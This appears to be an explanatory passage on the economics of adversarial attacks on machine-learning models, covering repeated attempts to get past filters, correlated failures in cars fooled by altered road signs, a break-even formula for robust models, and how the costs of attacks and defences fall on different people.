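For gatekeepers, the success rate of one attempt can be much lower than the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. If each attempt works with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

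1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts and a 95% chance in sixty. A spammer doesn't care which of a million messages arrives. Someone trying to publish a humiliating photograph of a former partner also needs only one version to get through, because other people can then copy it. A filter that stops 95% of attempts may give the former partner little protection unless the site also blocks the account after the first few attempts.

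Attempts are often not independent, which can reduce or increase the harm. If a filter is immune to a trick, repeating it a thousand times achieves nothing. In the tests of altered road signs on commercial cars, a given sticker worked on a given car either every time or never. A success rate of 5% could therefore mean that one model of car, making up 5% of the traffic, brakes every time it passes the poster. The average harm is the same as in the table, but the owners of that model face twenty times the average risk, and several of their cars might brake within minutes of each other.

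An attack on a model adds little harm while attackers have an easier way to get the same result. For instance, criminals who want money from a hospital currently encrypt its files and demand a ransom. Raff and colleagues expect this to change as companies improve their ordinary security, because fooling a model may eventually become the easiest way to attack them.

The earlier break-even formula for robust models weighted all errors equally, but Raff and colleagues point out that errors caused by an attacker can cost far more. For example, a borrower who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, or a court can force them to. A fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

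Let cₐ be the cost of an error caused by an attack and cₙ the cost of an ordinary one. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that attackers alter. If every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on others, the robust model is worth using when

cₐ ÷ cₙ > (1 − p) × z ÷ (p × (A − z)).

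Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and the robust one 90%. If 1% of inputs are under attack, the robust model is worth using when a successful attack costs more than 5.5 times as much as an ordinary mistake. If only 0.1% are, the attack has to cost more than about 56 times as much. Including the cost of training the robust model would raise both thresholds. Raff and colleagues advise against robust models except for governments, banks and successful suppliers whose models many other companies build into their products. A single error can be very expensive for a government or bank, and a weakness in a supplier's model affects all of its customers.

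### Who pays

The company that runs a model often bears only a small part of the loss. When a filter lets a scam through, the recipient loses the money. When a car brakes without reason, the driver behind, who never chose to rely on the system, may be hurt. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on defence than the total harm justifies.

Defences also harm ordinary users. Suppose a site receives a million posts a day, 1,000 of them altered to evade its filter, and 50 of these get through. If the operator lowers the blocking threshold, only 25 get through, but the share of harmless posts blocked rises from 1% to 1.2%. The filter then stops 25 more attacks a day and blocks about 2,000 more harmless posts, or 80 for each additional attack stopped. This reduces total harm only if letting one such attack through is more than 80 times as bad as blocking one harmless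 post.

An attacker expects to be blocked and has another version ready, while an ordinary user whose post is wrongly blocked may give up or never learn that nobody saw it. The moderation services tested in 2024 often wrongly flagged texts about minorities, so a stricter threshold could silence those groups more than others.

Other defences can exclude people in less obvious ways. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card for access to a model, which deters attackers but shuts out people without a card. They also suggest watching for unusual customers, such as a user of a translation service who appears to live in France but never translates to or from French. That user could be trying to copy the model, or could be an immigrant writing to relatives in two other languages. A detector of near-identical queries might mistake a photographer uploading a burst of almost identical pictures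 for an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues note the risk of such false alarms, because catching attackers who use several accounts means comparing each query with those of every other user.
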